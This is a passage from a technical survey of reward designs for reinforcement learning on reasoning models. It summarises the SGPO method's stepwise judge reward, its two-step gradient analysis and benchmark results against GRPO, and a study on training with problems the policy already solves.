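None of the adaptive switching experiments described so far in this section used a model that had already learned long-form reasoning. LASeR and BayesianRouter trained ordinary language models on preferences, ChipSeek trained coding models with brief preparation in reasoning, and RHYVE trained robots. The closest test on reasoning models is in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its method, SGPO, applies half of the per-problem rule by using a judge model only when every answer in a group is wrong.

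The judge sees a reference solution and finds the first error. If f is the fraction of the solution before that error, the reward is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−10(f − 0.5))

so a solution that goes wrong after 20 percent of its length earns about 0.05, and one that goes wrong after 80 percent earns about 0.95. SGPO then computes group advantages from these rewards as usual.

Chen, Li and colleagues analyse a two-step task in which the policy gets the first step right with probability p and, if it does, gets the second right with probability q. For groups of two, the average push towards the correct choice at each step is as follows.

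| Step | GRPO | SGPO |
|---|---|---|
| First | p(1 − p)q ÷ 2 | p(1 − p) ÷ 2 |
| Second | pq(1 − q) ÷ 2 | p²q(1 − q) ÷ 2 |

If the policy finishes correctly only 5 percent of the time after a good first step, SGPO reinforces that first step 20 times as strongly. But it learns the second step more slowly, by a factor of p, because when two failed attempts are compared, the one with the better first step gets a positive advantage for its wrong second step too. *CoRPO* describes this flaw. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that when p and q both start at one half, SGPO is still more likely to get both steps right after every update.

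In the experiments, policies trained for 12 passes through old AIME problems, and SGPO used the judge only during the first three. The table gives average scores on nine mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Before | GRPO | SGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.85 | 63.72 | 64.91 to 66.19, depending on the judge |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.58 | 53.06 | 53.81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.85 | 40.11 | 41.00 |
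| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.74 | 44.39 | 45.06 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.84 | 79.15 | 80.17 |

Three of these five policies were already reasoning models: QwQ-32B and the two distilled from DeepSeek-R1. SGPO had a higher average than GRPO every time, usually by about one point, and added at most about 2.5 percent to the total training time. Results on individual benchmarks were less consistent. On one Chinese examination, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 4.5 points lower with SGPO than with GRPO.

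SGPO's gain may come partly from information in the judge's reference solutions, which GRPO did not have. The comparison also doesn't show whether using the judge only on failed groups is better than using it on every problem, which a developer choosing a switching rule would need to know.

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) proposes almost the opposite rule. Its process reward is zero when every solution to a problem is wrong and strongest when every solution is right. The aim is to leave a struggling policy free to explore and to make a capable one refine its reasoning. Both rules are plausible, and choosing between them would require testing both on the same policy and problems.

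Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested several rewards for problems that a policy already solves. They trained two Qwen3 models, with thinking mode off, only on MATH problems that the starting model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
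| Answer check (GRPO) | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Answer check and a reward model | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Answer check and a judge of the reasoning | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| Answer check, with three imaginary failures added to each group | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| Answer check, with two deliberately wrong solutions in each group | 31.53 | 41.22 |

Judging the reasoning raised the smaller model's score by 1.1 points and lowered the larger model's by 0.5. The judge scored each solution as a whole, so this did not test rewards for separate steps. For the smaller model, treating each group as if it contained three failures worked better than the judge, even though this adds no information about which solutions are good.

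The most effective change kept the original reward source. Yang and colleagues asked the policy to write two wrong solutions for each group of eight, so that the answer check again gave different rewards within the group. When a reward stops producing a signal, changing the attempts being compared can therefore work better than replacing the reward.
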